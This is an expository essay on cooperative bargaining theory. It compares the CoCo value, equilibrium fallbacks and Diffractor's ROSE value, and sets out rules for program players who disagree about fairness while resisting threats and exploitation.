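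Column gets the first term minus the second. Without harm, the best team result is 5 each and the contest is worth 0.5 to Row, so the CoCo value is (5.5, 4.5). They reach this when Row defects, Column cooperates, and Row gives Column 4.5 of its 10. With harm, the contest is worth 1 to Row, so the value is (6, 4) and Row gives Column only 4.

With payments allowed, the power to harm Column gains Row half a unit, compared with 1.5 units in the game without payments. If Row carried out the harm, Row would lose one unit and Column would lose two. Row's payoff would therefore rise by one unit relative to Column's, and Row gets half of that. Column's losses no longer count double, because a unit of money is worth the same to both players.

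Kalai and Kalai show that in games with payments, the CoCo value matches earlier solutions by Nash, Raiffa and Selten, which differ when payments aren't possible. Payments turn the frontier into a straight line on which each dollar one player gains is a dollar the other loses. The rules behind these solutions then all divide the gain over any threat point equally.

The threats can be quite mild. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which two hot-dog vendors can each sell at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Each does best at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and make $300 and $100. Each vendor's threat is also just to go to the beach. They would make the most in total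 if the first took the beach and the second took the airport, earning $600 and $80. The CoCo value gives them $440 and $240, so the first vendor pays the second $160.

The CoCo value also depends on outside options. Suppose a manufacturer can make an item for $40 and a distributor can sell it for $100. Under the CoCo value, they split the $60 profit equally. If the manufacturer could sell the item elsewhere for $60, it would get $40 of the profit and the distributor $20. Kalai and Kalai show that each dollar by which the outside price exceeds the cost moves 50 cents from the distributor to the manufacturer. This splits the difference, which the outside-option principle rules out when the manufacturer wouldn't really leave.

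Players may disagree about who would win the contest. Kalai and Kalai imagine two professional wrestlers who compete for $1,000 and share a $500 bonus if they put on a good show. Each may think he would win a real fight. They could settle this with a private bout and then stage the public match, dividing the money so that the private winner gets $1,250 and the loser $250. This works because the private bout does little damage, but Row could hardly test its harm action on Column in the same way.

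### The axioms behind it

Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from conditions that an arbitrator might want a solution to satisfy. Five of them are enough when both players know the whole payoff table:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the largest total they can produce.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to one player's payoffs in every cell adds the same constant to that player's value.
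- Payoff dominance: a player who gets more than the other in every cell has a value at least as high as the other's.
- Invariance to redundant strategies: adding or removing an action that only duplicates a mixture of other actions changes nothing.
- Action monotonicity: removing one of a player's actions can't increase that player's value, so an extra action can't lower it.

When players have private information, a sixth condition requires that giving a player less information can't increase its value.

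In the example, these conditions lead to (6, 4). Suppose Row could only harm and Column had an extra action paying (6, 4). Row would then finish exactly 2 ahead of Column whatever happened. By shift invariance and payoff dominance, Row's value must be at least 2 more than Column's. The largest total is 10, so Row gets at least 6.

By action monotonicity, giving Row its other actions back can't lower its value. Then removing Column's extra action can't raise Column's value, and since the largest total is still 10, Row's value can't fall. Row must therefore get at least 6 in the real game. The same argument for Column starts from defecting, which never leaves Column more than 2 behind Row, and shows that Column must get at least 4. Since the total can't exceed 10, Row gets exactly 6 and Column exactly 4. In games where a player's best contest strategy is random, the proof also needs the condition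 on redundant strategies.

### Extending the value to games without payments

Row and Column can't pay each other in the original game, but we can still apply the CoCo value by using an imaginary currency. Its exchange rates are the importance weights, 1 for Row and 2 for Column, set by the slope of the efficient frontier.

With these weights, mutual defection gives (2, 2) in the currency and harm gives (1, −2). The largest total is 10, or 5 each, and the contest is worth 1.5 to Row, so the CoCo value in the currency is (6.5, 3.5). Dividing Column's share by its weight gives (6.5, 1.75), the same deal that Nash's method gives. If Column doubled all its payoffs, its weight would fall to 1 and the programs would run the same lottery.

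Because the currency doesn't exist, the players can use the result only if it lies on the frontier and neither owes the other a payment. One calculation finds that point when the frontier is straight, but the weights vary along a curved frontier, so the players must look for a deal that the calculation leaves unchanged.

In the earlier example, Alice and Bob can spend resources on each other's goals, and they get (10, 3.16) if each spends everything on their own goals. At the egalitarian deal (10.89, 4.05), Bob's weight is 2.03, and the calculation returns (11.35, 3.83). They can't quite achieve this pair, and it gives Alice more than the deal does, so the egalitarian deal fails the test. At the Nash deal (11.31, 3.84), Bob's weight is 1.92. Alice and Bob both gain about 1.31 in the currency, so neither owes the other a transfer and the deal passes.

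In 1963, John Harsanyi extended the Nash rule to games with no given disagreement point and to games with more than two players. For two players, he arrived at Nash's variable-threat solution. If the players can pay each other, this solution gives the CoCo value. If all a player can do alone is refuse, and refusal leads to fixed payoffs, it reduces to the ordinary Nash rule.

However, the imaginary currency builds in a choice of bargaining rule. Kalai and Kalai point out that the earlier variable-threat solutions no longer coincide when players cannot pay each other, because they rest on bargaining rules with incompatible axioms. They expected any extension of the CoCo value to such games to require choosing among those rules.

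*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) supports using the Nash rule once the players have a disagreement point. It introduces a similar decomposition for bargaining rules and uses it to formulate a CoCo axiom. The Nash rule is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and doesn't depend on the units of utility. This result doesn't settle whether threats should determine the disagreement point, because a bargaining problem already includes one.

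### A reward for finding ways to hurt people

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor accepts what the CoCo value recommends for the hot-dog vendors but objects to using it as a general rule. If players know the rule will decide their shares, each has a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt the others, even if nobody ever uses them. Suppose a player acquires an action that costs it nothing and that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The rule lets the player demand $500 for not using it.

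The table shows what happens if Row develops more damaging versions of harm, each of which still gives Row 1.

| Column's payoff if harmed | Deal without payments | Deal with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Row has no harm action | (5, 2.5) | (5.5, 4.5) |
| −1 | (6.5, 1.75) | (6, 4) |
| −4.5 | (10, 0) | (7.75, 2.25) |
| −19 | (10, 0) | (15, −5) |

Without payments, Row can't get more than 10, because no action gives it more. Payments remove that limit. In the last row, Column pays Row 5 of its own money and ends up worse off than under mutual defection. The deal is still efficient because the harm never happens. But developing the weapon may have cost money, and Column may have spent money on defenses or a weapon of its own. The payoff table doesn't include those costs, so a rule that is efficient for every table can still encourage waste before the game begins.

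Diffractor traces the problem to action monotonicity, the step in the proof that restores Row's other actions. If Row could do nothing except harm, through no fault of its own, Column might well give it a lot to accept another outcome. But that doesn't mean Column should give as much when Row could defect or cooperate instead.

Diffractor tests the axiom on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve they get 2 each, and if neither does they get 0. If one driver has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve, and the driver gets 4. If the driver had a steering wheel, the opponent could ask to take turns swerving, and the driver would get 2.5 on average. Being able to swerve would therefore make the driver worse off, which action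 monotonicity forbids.

The CoCo value avoids this result. Even when one driver has no steering wheel and can only go straight, it assigns both drivers 2.5, with the locked driver paying the other 1.5 of its 4 to swerve. The split is equal because the CoCo value takes into account the other driver's threat to crash, which would lose that driver 1 but the locked driver 4.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with an example that has almost the same payoffs. Two neighbours share a lawn that one of them should water. The one who waters it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither or both water it, they get nothing. The CoCo value is (3, 3), so one waters and the other pays them 2. Suppose the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks and the arbitrator now recommends (1, 5), on the grounds that the first neighbour will water the lawn anyway. The neighbour who can't help then does better than the one who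 can, so both have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The first neighbour could also irrevocably instruct a gardener to water only if paid 4, which would reverse the shares. Kalai and Kalai conclude that an arbitrator has to balance such competing commitments.

The two examples differ mainly in how the player lost the option. Diffractor's driver has bad luck with the car, whereas the neighbour may have broken the sprinkler on purpose. A rule based only on the payoff table must treat these cases the same. Players will get rid of options if the rule lets them benefit from having fewer, and will acquire ways to harm each other if it never does. Both are easy in a program game, where a player can submit a program that never yields or one that names a harmful fallback.

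Kalai and Kalai concede that the payoffs alone may not settle what is fair. If the first neighbour owns the lawn and the second only enjoys looking at it, it may seem unfair for the first to demand payment for watering it, and (1, 5) may be more reasonable than (3, 3). The payoffs are the same as when the second neighbour's sprinkler is broken, but the payoff table doesn't show who owns the lawn.

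Similarly, what a player could extract differs from what it ought to get. Kohlberg and Neyman apply their value to a simple model of corruption in which a public official can grant building permits. The model can estimate how much power the official has to demand bribes without implying that the official deserves them. Someone predicting a bargain may therefore need to count threats that someone choosing a fair rule would leave out.

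### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A reader of Diffractor's post objects to judging a threat by whether a player would still want to carry it out once talks have failed. The reader argues that this test comes too late, because a player can choose its whole policy in advance, including what to do if talks fail. If a policy of harming the other player when talks fail leads to better deals, and the harm almost never has to be carried out, choosing that policy is rational. Updateless and functional decision theory, which evaluate policies this way, would support that choice. In Chicken, a driver who can still steer could adopt the policy of going straight if no deal is reached.

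This reply depends on how Column responds. If Column always gives in, the threat gets Row 6.5 instead of 5. If Column's program refuses any deal that gives it less than 2.5, the fallback actions run and Row gets 1. Row therefore expects to gain from the threat only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is below 3/11, or about 27%. Refusing would also hurt Column, which would get −1 instead of 1.75. But Column can choose its policy in advance too, and it loses nothing from a policy of refusing if that policy persuades Row not to make the threat. Reasoning about policies shows that a threat can be rational, but it doesn't determine which player should give way.

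Another reply is that the rule is sound because the situation it evaluates already includes people's dislike of threats. Some of that dislike is empathy, which belongs in the payoffs. If guilt about harming Column cost Row three units of utility, the payoffs from harm would be (−2, −1) and the threat would gain Row nothing. The rest may come from laws and customs, which are agreements people have already reached. A threat seems to cancel those agreements and return everyone to where they were before making them, which people have good reason not to want.

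This protects Column only if Row has such feelings or such agreements are already in place. Between strangers with neither, the rule still gives more to the more ruthless player. Row gets 6.5 if it doesn't mind hurting Column, compared with 5 if it does.

Diffractor's alternative, an equilibrium disagreement point, doesn't reward players for being able to do harm they wouldn't want to do. But it gives them more reason than variable threats do to change what they want before bargaining begins. In the previous section's example, Row gets 7.25 instead of 5 after coming to enjoy harming Column, a gain of 2.25. With variable threats, the changed Row also gets 7.25, but it would have got 6.5 without changing, so it gains only 0.75.

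## Can a rule deny threats any reward?

Diffractor proposed two ways to divide the gains from an agreement without rewarding players for the harm they could do. The first uses an equilibrium as the disagreement point. The second, the ROSE value, depends on how much each player could get by moving first. Both proposals are posts on the online forum LessWrong and are not peer-reviewed. Both start from games in which the players can pay each other, so payoffs here are amounts of money unless stated otherwise.

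### Falling back on an equilibrium

In the first proposal, the players choose a correlated equilibrium as their fallback, find the plan with the largest total payoff, and split the gain over the fallback equally. With or without the harm action, Row and Column's only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives them (2, 1), a total of 3. The largest total is 10, so each player gains 3.5 and the deal is (5.5, 4.5).

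Correlated equilibria are convenient because the condition for obeying an instruction is a set of linear inequalities in the plan's probabilities. If two plans satisfy the inequalities, any mixture of them does too, so the possible fallback payoffs form a convex set. Linear inequalities are also easy to solve, so a computer can find a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game. Simple procedures for adjusting play also converge to one reasonably fast. Nash equilibria lack both advantages because their conditions multiply the players' probabilities together and so are not linear. However, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* leaves open whether a good procedure exists for reaching the efficient correlated equilibria.

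The proposal's main weakness is that games usually have many correlated equilibria. In Chicken, it is an equilibrium for the first driver to go straight and get 4 while the second swerves and gets 1. The reverse is also an equilibrium, as is any lottery between the two. All of these already give the largest total, 5, so there is no gain left to split and the fallback becomes the final outcome. The first driver can therefore get anything from 1 to 4. Since each driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, the proposal allows every efficient division that both drivers would have accepted anyway.

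### When one player can only pay

The ROSE value starts from a simpler case where only one player has a decision to make. Suppose Bob owns a field next to Alice's café, and all Alice can do is pay him.

| Bob's choice | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | $45 | $25 | $70 |
| Car park | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Rubbish dump | −$50 | $30 | −$20 |

Left alone, Bob would build the car park. The garden has the largest total, so Alice pays him $15 to plant it, plus a cent to make him prefer it. Ignoring the cent, Bob gets the $40 he could have had anyway and Alice gets the other $30. If A and B are their payoffs, then in general

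Alice gets max(A + B) − max B, and Bob gets max B.

Under the CoCo value, Bob would threaten to open the dump and end up with $75, while Alice would lose $5. One fix is to assume that Bob will build the car park if talks fail, and to split the gain over that outcome equally, which gives Alice $15 and Bob $55. But then a tiny change in what Bob wants can greatly change the deal. Suppose he could also open a scrapyard, which would cost Alice $20 and pay him $39.99. He would still prefer the car park, so the deal wouldn't change. If the scrapyard paid him $40.01, he would prefer it, the gain would be measured from that outcome instead, and Alice's share would fall from $15 to about $5. Under the ROSE value, her share would fall by one cent.

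When a reader asked why this kind of continuity matters, Diffractor replied that it is mathematically appealing and that a small payment should restore the old incentives if the other player's preferences shift slightly.

The ROSE value also satisfies an axiom called threat resistance. This axiom requires that the deal stay the same if the players are given buttons that destroy some of any player's payoff, including their own. Pressing a button has no other effect, and a player can do it alongside any action. The deal must stay the same however much the buttons can destroy. Diffractor points out that one player's buttons may be far more powerful than the other's. If they had to be equally powerful, one could argue that the threats cancel out.

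### Why Bob gets exactly $40

In this simple case, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies threat resistance and four other conditions. The deal must be efficient, both players must get at least what they can guarantee alone, duplicate actions must make no difference, and Bob must not benefit from having fewer actions. The proof changes Bob's options in four steps:

1. Give Bob an extra action, "settle", that pays Alice $30 and him $40, and take away every action that pays Alice less than $30. Bob can now only settle or plant the garden. Alice can guarantee $30 by paying nothing, and Bob can guarantee $40 by settling. The largest total is $70, so the deal must be $30 and $40.
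2. Add the buttons. By threat resistance, the deal stays the same.
3. Bring back the car park and the dump. Bob could already produce the car park's payoffs by settling and destroying $30 of Alice's. He could match the dump by destroying $80 of hers and $10 of his own. Both are duplicates, so the deal stays the same.
4. Take away the buttons and the settle action. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than $40, and he can still guarantee $40 by building the car park. Efficiency gives Alice the remaining $30.

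Bob now has exactly his original choices, and the same steps work for any other payoffs.

The last step uses action monotonicity, the axiom that Diffractor had blamed for the CoCo value's treatment of threats. The axiom has to hold only for Bob, since Alice has no actions to gain or lose. Under these conditions, Bob's share also doesn't depend on how useful he is, so he would still get $40 if the garden were worth $4,500 to Alice.

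### When both players can act

To extend the rule, Diffractor imagines that one player goes first. The first player commits to an action, or to a random choice among actions. The second player would then do whatever pays it most, so the first pays it just enough to choose the reply with the largest total instead. What the first player keeps is its extractable surplus. For an action r of Row's, this is

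S(r) = max(Row's payoff + Column's payoff) − max(Column's payoff),

where both maxima run over Column's replies to r. Column's surplus is defined the same way with the roles swapped.

| Commitment | Largest total | Other player's best payoff | Extractable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Row defects | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Row harms | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Column cooperates | 10 | 10 | 0 |
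| Column defects | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Neither player can do better here by randomising, so Row can extract 9 and Column can extract 3.

If Row goes first, it commits to defecting. Column would otherwise defect too and get 1, so Row pays it 1 to cooperate and keeps 9 of the 10. If Column goes first and defects, Row would also defect and get 2, so Column can pay Row 2 to cooperate and keep 3 of its 5. But that plan yields a total of only 5, so Row makes a better offer: Row defects, Column cooperates, and Row pays Column the 3 it could have extracted and keeps 7.

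The ROSE value is the average over the two orders, which explains its full name, random-order surplus extraction. The average of (9,1) and (7,3) is (8,2). As a formula,

Row's ROSE value = ½ max(total) + ½ (Row's largest surplus − Column's largest surplus),

which is 5 + ½(9 − 3) = 8. To carry this out, Row's program defects, Column's cooperates, and Row pays Column 2.

The formula resembles the CoCo value, except that the players compare surpluses instead of payoffs, which removes the reward for harm. If Row could destroy 5 units of Column's payoff whatever Column did, the largest total and Column's best payoff would both fall by 5, so Row's surplus would stay the same. The harm action in the example has a surplus of only 1, so Row would never commit to it, however much it damaged Column.

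The rule can let the second player see the probabilities the first has chosen, but it must hide the action actually drawn. Suppose Alice and Bob each name heads or tails. Alice wins $1 from Bob if they match and loses $1 if they don't, or she can pass and take 50 cents. Bob can keep her from averaging more than 50 cents by choosing at random. But if whoever went second could see the other's choice, Alice would get $1 when she went second and 50 cents when she went first, averaging 75 cents over the two orders. Bob would then do better by rejecting the rule.

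A more serious difficulty is that Column, who moves second, can in effect move first by announcing a policy for responding to each of Row's actions. Row would then have to choose its action with that policy in mind. Row could in turn announce how it will respond to Column's policies, and so on. From Column's first policy onwards, players can gain by promising to punish anyone who doesn't give in. Diffractor stops the sequence before that point by assuming that the second player maximises its payoff. A program that refuses low offers even when accepting would give it a higher payoff violates that assumption, so the ROSE value is better understood as a rule players could adopt than as a prediction of how they would bargain.

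Diffractor at first had no proof that ROSE is the only acceptable rule when both players can act. A later proof has the same structure as the one above, but it needs axioms that are less obvious, and Diffractor wasn't fully satisfied with it.

### Resisting threats can widen the gap

The table compares the two proposals with the CoCo value as Row's harm action becomes more damaging.

| Column's payoff if harmed | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
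|---|---|---|---|
| Row has no harm action | (5.5, 4.5) | (5.5, 4.5) | (8, 2) |
| −1 | (6, 4) | (5.5, 4.5) | (8, 2) |
| −19 | (15, −5) | (5.5, 4.5) | (8, 2) |

Column gets more under ROSE than under the CoCo value when the harm is severe, but only half as much when it is mild. Row's large share under ROSE doesn't depend on harm. Column's cooperation raises the total from 3 to 10 when Row defects, while Row's cooperation raises it only from 3 to 5 when Column defects. Whoever goes first takes the whole increase, so Row benefits from being able to do more with Column's help. A rule can resist threats whether or not that is a good reason for a larger share. The equilibrium fallback also ignores harm entirely, yet it gives Column more than twice as much as ROSE does.

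ROSE also discourages players from changing what they want more than the other two rules do. If Row came to enjoy harming Column and got 2.5 from it instead of 1, its share would rise from 5.5 to 6.75 with an equilibrium fallback and from 6 to 6.75 under the CoCo value. Under ROSE it would rise only from 8 to about 8.22, because the main effect is that Column, when going first, has to give Row a little more to get it to cooperate.

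ROSE does less to discourage players from throwing away options. In Chicken it gives both drivers 2.5, but if one car has no steering wheel, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. Diffractor wanted this result for a driver with bad luck. But in the lawn example, a neighbour with a broken sprinkler gets 5 instead of 3, so both neighbours have the reason for sabotage that Kalai and Kalai warned about. Under ROSE, an extra action can hurt the player who goes second, but never the player who goes first.

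One reader of *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* remarks that it would be better to decide which axioms are dispensable before having a motive to drop one. Otherwise, as the sprinkler example suggests, people who start from how unpleasant threats are will readily give up action monotonicity, while those who start from sabotage will want to keep it.

### ROSE without payments

If Row and Column can't pay each other, they can apply the same rule using the imaginary currency from the previous section, in which one unit of Column's payoff counts as two of Row's. Each player's largest surplus is then 8, so each gets half of the total of 10. Converting back gives (5, 2.5), whether or not Row can harm Column. Nash's variable threats gave (6.5, 1.75) when Row could harm Column.

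The rule takes a simple form in a pure bargaining problem, where the players get fixed payoffs unless they agree on an outcome. Let X be the most Row can get without pushing Column below its disagreement payoff, and let Y be the most Column can get without doing the same to Row. A ROSE point is an efficient outcome (x, y) at which both players concede equally from those maximum demands, measured in the imaginary currency:

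Row's weight × (X − x) = Column's weight × (Y − y).

If Row and Column's disagreement point is (2, 1), then X is 8 and Y is 4. At (5, 2.5), Row concedes 3 and Column concedes 1.5. Multiplying Column's concession by its weight of 2 also gives 3.

This condition depends on the disagreement point only through the two maximum demands. In the next table, Row's disagreement payoff stays at 2 while Column's falls.

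| Disagreement point | Nash rule | ROSE point |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (5, 2.5) | (5, 2.5) |
| (2, 0) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |
| (2, −1) | (7, 1.5) | (6, 2) |
| (2, −4) | (10, 0) | (6, 2) |

Once Column's disagreement payoff reaches 0, Row can demand the whole efficient line. Lowering it further doesn't let Row demand more, so the ROSE point stops moving. In Diffractor's example, two people settle on terms and then learn that sharks will eat one of them if they disagree. They should change the terms only if that person's ability to walk away had been limiting what the other could ask for.

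Every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who picks the outcome, provided the winner can't push the loser below the disagreement payoff. To see why, consider the straight line that touches the frontier at the ROSE point and runs from where Row gets X to where Column gets Y. Because the players make equal concessions, the ROSE point is halfway between those two ends. No feasible outcome lies above the line, so when Row gets X, Column gets no more than at that end of the line, and the same holds for Row when Column gets Y. The coin toss gives each player the average of their payoffs from the two favourite outcomes, which is therefore no better for either player than the ROSE point.

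The coin toss, which Diffractor calls the random dictator, is a useful minimum because it gives nobody a reason to lie. The winner gets the outcome it names, so each player should name its true favourite. The Nash rule can give a player less than this minimum. Suppose Row's favourite outcome is (10, 4), Column's is (2, 5), they can randomise between them, and both get 0 if they disagree. The coin toss gives (6, 4.5), which is also the ROSE point. The Nash rule picks (10, 4), because Row gains a lot and Column loses little. Column can object that it would rather toss the coin, but someone could reasonably prefer the Nash outcome and give up the guarantee that each player does at least as well as under the coin toss.

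### Too many ROSE points

Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points. Suppose two players can randomise among (10,0), (0,10) and (8,8), and get nothing if they disagree. The obvious deal, (8,8), is a ROSE point because both players concede 2 from their maximum demand of 10. But (8.75, 5) is one too. Between (8,8) and (10,0), the second player gives up 4 units for each unit the first gains, so the first player's payoffs get a weight of 4. The first player's concession of 1.25 then counts as 5, the same as the second player's. By symmetry, (5, 8.75) is a third ROSE point. At (8.75, 5), the second player gets only the average payoff from a coin toss between (10,0) and (0,10), and loses 3 compared with (8,8) while the first gains 0.75.

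Diffractor suggests treating the choice among ROSE points as another bargaining problem. The players guarantee each other the payoff from their own worst ROSE point, use those guarantees as the new disagreement point, and repeat. In the example, each player starts with a guarantee of 5. The new problem again has three ROSE points, and each player's guarantee rises to 6.875, then to about 7.58 in the next round. The guarantees approach 8, so the players end up at (8,8). They can stop after a few rounds without losing much. Diffractor has not proved that the process works in general, and credits Harsanyi with the same idea for his own solution. Harsanyi also thought that with many players, an agreement might last simply because nobody could work out a nearby alternative.

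A stubborn player might still hold out over the last fraction of a unit. Diffractor accepts that nobody can prevent this, but thinks the other players can respond so that the stubborn player doesn't benefit, for instance by sometimes refusing a slightly unfair deal.

There is also no proof that every game without payments has a ROSE solution. Diffractor proved that solutions of this type exist for a broad class of rules, but ROSE fails one of the theorem's conditions, which is that a player whose own payoffs carry no weight must still receive something for helping others. Under ROSE, a helper receives only enough to cover what it gives up, and that amount shrinks to zero as the helper's weight does. Diffractor hopes to repair the proof.

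### Threats that depend on the reply

The buttons in the threat-resistance axiom do the same damage whatever the other player does, but the damage from most threats depends on the other player's action. Suppose Row, who can still pay and be paid, gets a new action called "retaliate". It counts as defecting if Column cooperates, with payoffs (10, 0), and as harming if Column defects, with payoffs (1, −1).

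If Row commits to retaliating, the largest total is still 10, but Column's best payoff falls from 1 to 0. Row's surplus rises from 9 to 10 and the ROSE value becomes (8.5, 1.5), so the conditional threat moves half a unit from Column to Row. Threatening worse harm gains Row nothing more, because Column's best reply is already to cooperate.

Two things limit what conditional threats can achieve. A player can't extract more than its own best payoff in the table, and the other player also gets a turn to go first. Suppose Column had a similar action that paid (0, 5) if Row cooperated and (−1, 0) otherwise. Column's surplus would rise from 3 to 5, and with both threats available the ROSE value would be (7.5, 2.5), which gives Column more than it got when neither player had a threat. In general, though, the ROSE value still rewards players for finding actions that make every reply except giving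 in worse for the other player.

This matters for programs because a program that reads the other's code can easily make its action depend on what the other will do. Players who apply ROSE to the original table of actions get (8,2) and ignore such programs. If they apply it to a table whose rows and columns are programs, conditional threats count.

It is hard to see how a rule could ignore every conditional threat, because legitimate defence has the same structure. A guard dog makes burglary worse for the burglar and does nothing to anyone who stays away. A rule that ignored the dog would let the burglar bargain as though the house were unprotected. To distinguish the dog from Row's retaliation, the rule would need information about who owns the house, which the payoffs don't include.

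Diffractor later reported a possible rule that would also resist conditional threats, then found that it didn't. A second candidate was said to "provably" avoid the problem, though a lot of work remained. The comment announcing it contains no formula or proof, and the newer posts on Diffractor's list as of December 2024 are about other subjects, mainly decision theory.

### Bread that is already baked

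In a comment on the ROSE proposal, a reader asks how a baker could make a living under it. Bob has baked a loaf, which he can give to Alice or throw away. Suppose it is worth $5 to her and nothing to him. One cent is enough to make him prefer handing it over, so that is all Alice pays. If the ingredients cost $1, Bob loses 99 cents. A baker who expects this won't bake, even though the loaf is worth more to Alice than it costs to make.

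In economics, the hold-up problem arises when one person has to spend money before bargaining starts and the other then bargains as if the money had never been spent. Carmichael and MacLeod (2003) show that caring about sunk costs, which economics courses teach students to ignore, can help people invest efficiently in a simple model of joint production. ROSE takes no account of sunk costs.

Bob could call Alice before he bakes. He could then keep the $1 instead of baking, so she has to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can promise $1.01 either way or $2.02 if she takes the loaf. This keeps the bakery from losing money, but Bob still earns only a cent per loaf, however much his customers like bread.

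Bob does much better if he can commit to a price. Suppose he can announce that he will throw the loaf away unless Alice pays $5, and Alice can commit to paying nothing. This is a pure bargaining problem with maximum demands of $5 each, and its ROSE point is a price of $2.50. But Bob's price is a conditional threat to destroy something Alice wants, and he would gain nothing by destroying it. A rule that gave such threats no reward would leave him with the cent.

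## What can programs do when they disagree about what is fair?

Suppose Row and Column both accept the Nash rule but disagree about whether Row's power to harm Column should count. Row thinks it should, so it favors (6.5, 1.75), while Column thinks it shouldn't and favors (5, 2.5). Each player writes the outcome it considers fair into its program, and if the programs can't agree on a lottery, both defect and the payoffs are (2, 1).

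If both players insist, Row gets 3 less than it would under Column's proposal, and Column gets 0.75 less than it would under Row's. Column could avoid this by submitting a program that accepts whatever Row calls fair, as long as Column gets more than 1. But if Row expects such a program, it has a reason to call (7.9, 1.05) fair, whatever it believes. The proposal alone doesn't reveal whether Row is sincere, so a program that accepts sincere proposals of this kind also rewards insincere ones.

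### Accepting less when the other side also loses

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a middle course between a player insisting on its own idea of fairness and giving in to the other player's. A player may accept less than it considers its fair share, but only if the other player also gets less than what the first player considers the other player's fair share.

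His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose you consider (12, 12) fair, with your payoff listed first, and the other player considers (11, 13) fair. If you accept (11, 13), the other player benefits from its slanted idea of fairness. If you accept (10, 11) instead, the other player gains nothing by disagreeing, because it would have got 12 by agreeing with you. The other player can also accept (10, 11), because you get less than the 11 it thought you deserved. Both of you consider the result unfair, but it is better than 8 each.

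Under this rule, Column can accept an unfavourable deal if it gives Row less than 5, and Row can accept one if it gives Column less than 1.75. For example, (4.5, 1.6) meets both conditions and is much better for both than (2, 1).

To find such a deal, Yudkowsky suggests that each player prepare a series of offers that starts with its own fair outcome and gets worse for both players, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Unless one player's idea of fairness is very skewed, the two series should meet. If they don't, the players fall back on the disagreement point.

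### Refusing at random

If Column gets a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it can get the same effect by sometimes refusing. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested this for the four-round example. If you accept (11, 13) with 80% probability and otherwise both defect, the other player expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get by proposing (12, 12). Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, argues for a slightly lower probability, so that a player does worse by making an unfair proposal than a fair one. He takes the rule from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky in which children learn it by dividing sweets.

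If Column accepts Row's proposal of (6.5, 1.75) with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 2 + 4.5p, which is below 5 as long as p is below two thirds. In general, the limit on p is Row's fair gain divided by the gain it asks for, here 3/4.5. The table gives the payoffs at this limit, and Column's program would stay just below it.

| Row proposes | Limit on Column's acceptance probability | Row expects | Column expects |
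|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2.5) | accepts for certain | 5 | 2.5 |
| (6, 2) | 75% | 5 | 1.75 |
| (6.5, 1.75) | 66⅔% | 5 | 1.5 |
| (7, 1.5) | 60% | 5 | 1.3 |
| (8, 1) | 50% | 5 | 1 |

The shared random draw can also determine whether Column refuses. For the proposal of (6.5, 1.75), Row defects and Column cooperates just over 43% of the time, Row cooperates and Column defects just over 23% of the time, and both defect the rest of the time.

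Column could deter Row with a harsher rule. One of Samin's readers suggests that a player offered a fraction of a sum of money should accept with a probability equal to that fraction. The proposer then does best by offering half. But someone offered $4 out of $10 would accept only 40% of the time, even though accepting just under 83% of the time is enough to make the offer unprofitable. Samin's rule therefore wastes less when the other side has made an honest mistake.

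Even a small chance of refusal can greatly reduce a program's expected payoff if the disagreement point is terrible. In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver gets −100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. He supposes a fair result is 2 each. A driver facing an opponent committed to going straight should then swerve about 97% of the time. That driver's expected payoff is roughly −4, compared with −1 from always swerving and −100 from never swerving.

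The rule also fails if the proposer can try again. Suppose Row proposes (6.5, 1.75) and, if Column refuses, proposes (5, 2.5), which Column accepts. Row's expected payoff is then about 6. Samin suggests rejecting unfair offers until the other side has made its final offer, and randomising only then. A reader objects that people sometimes have good reasons to come back with a better offer, for example because their alternative turned out worse than they had thought. Column often can't tell such a person from someone exploiting its rule. Programs that submit one final proposal avoid this problem, but they lose the chance to renegotiate after making incompatible demands.

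### Each player gets what the other thinks it deserves

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler solution, in which each player gets what the other thinks they deserve. Column thinks Row deserves 5 and Row thinks Column deserves 1.75, so the payoffs are (5, 1.75).

The programs can produce this outcome by running Row's preferred lottery half the time, Column's a quarter of the time, and mutual defection the other quarter. Column does better than it would by randomly refusing Row's proposal, which gives (5, 1.5), and Row does better than it would by accepting Column's proposal half the time, which gives (3.5, 1.75). Any outcome that is better for either player would give one of them more than the other thinks it deserves.

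The formula works only when the players' claims conflict. If Row considered (5, 2.5) fair and Column considered (6.5, 1.75) fair, the formula would give (6.5, 2.5), which isn't feasible. But each player would be offering the other more than the other claims, so they could accept either proposal.

Row can't raise its own payoff by exaggerating, because only Column's opinion of what is fair affects that payoff, but Row can't lower it that way either. If Row claims that (7, 1.5) is fair, the result is (5, 1.5), so Column loses a quarter of a unit and Row loses nothing. A reader points out that each player can therefore punish the other without losing anything. A player who cares mainly about their own payoff but likes to see the other do badly would do this, and a player who is indifferent to the other's payoff might too.

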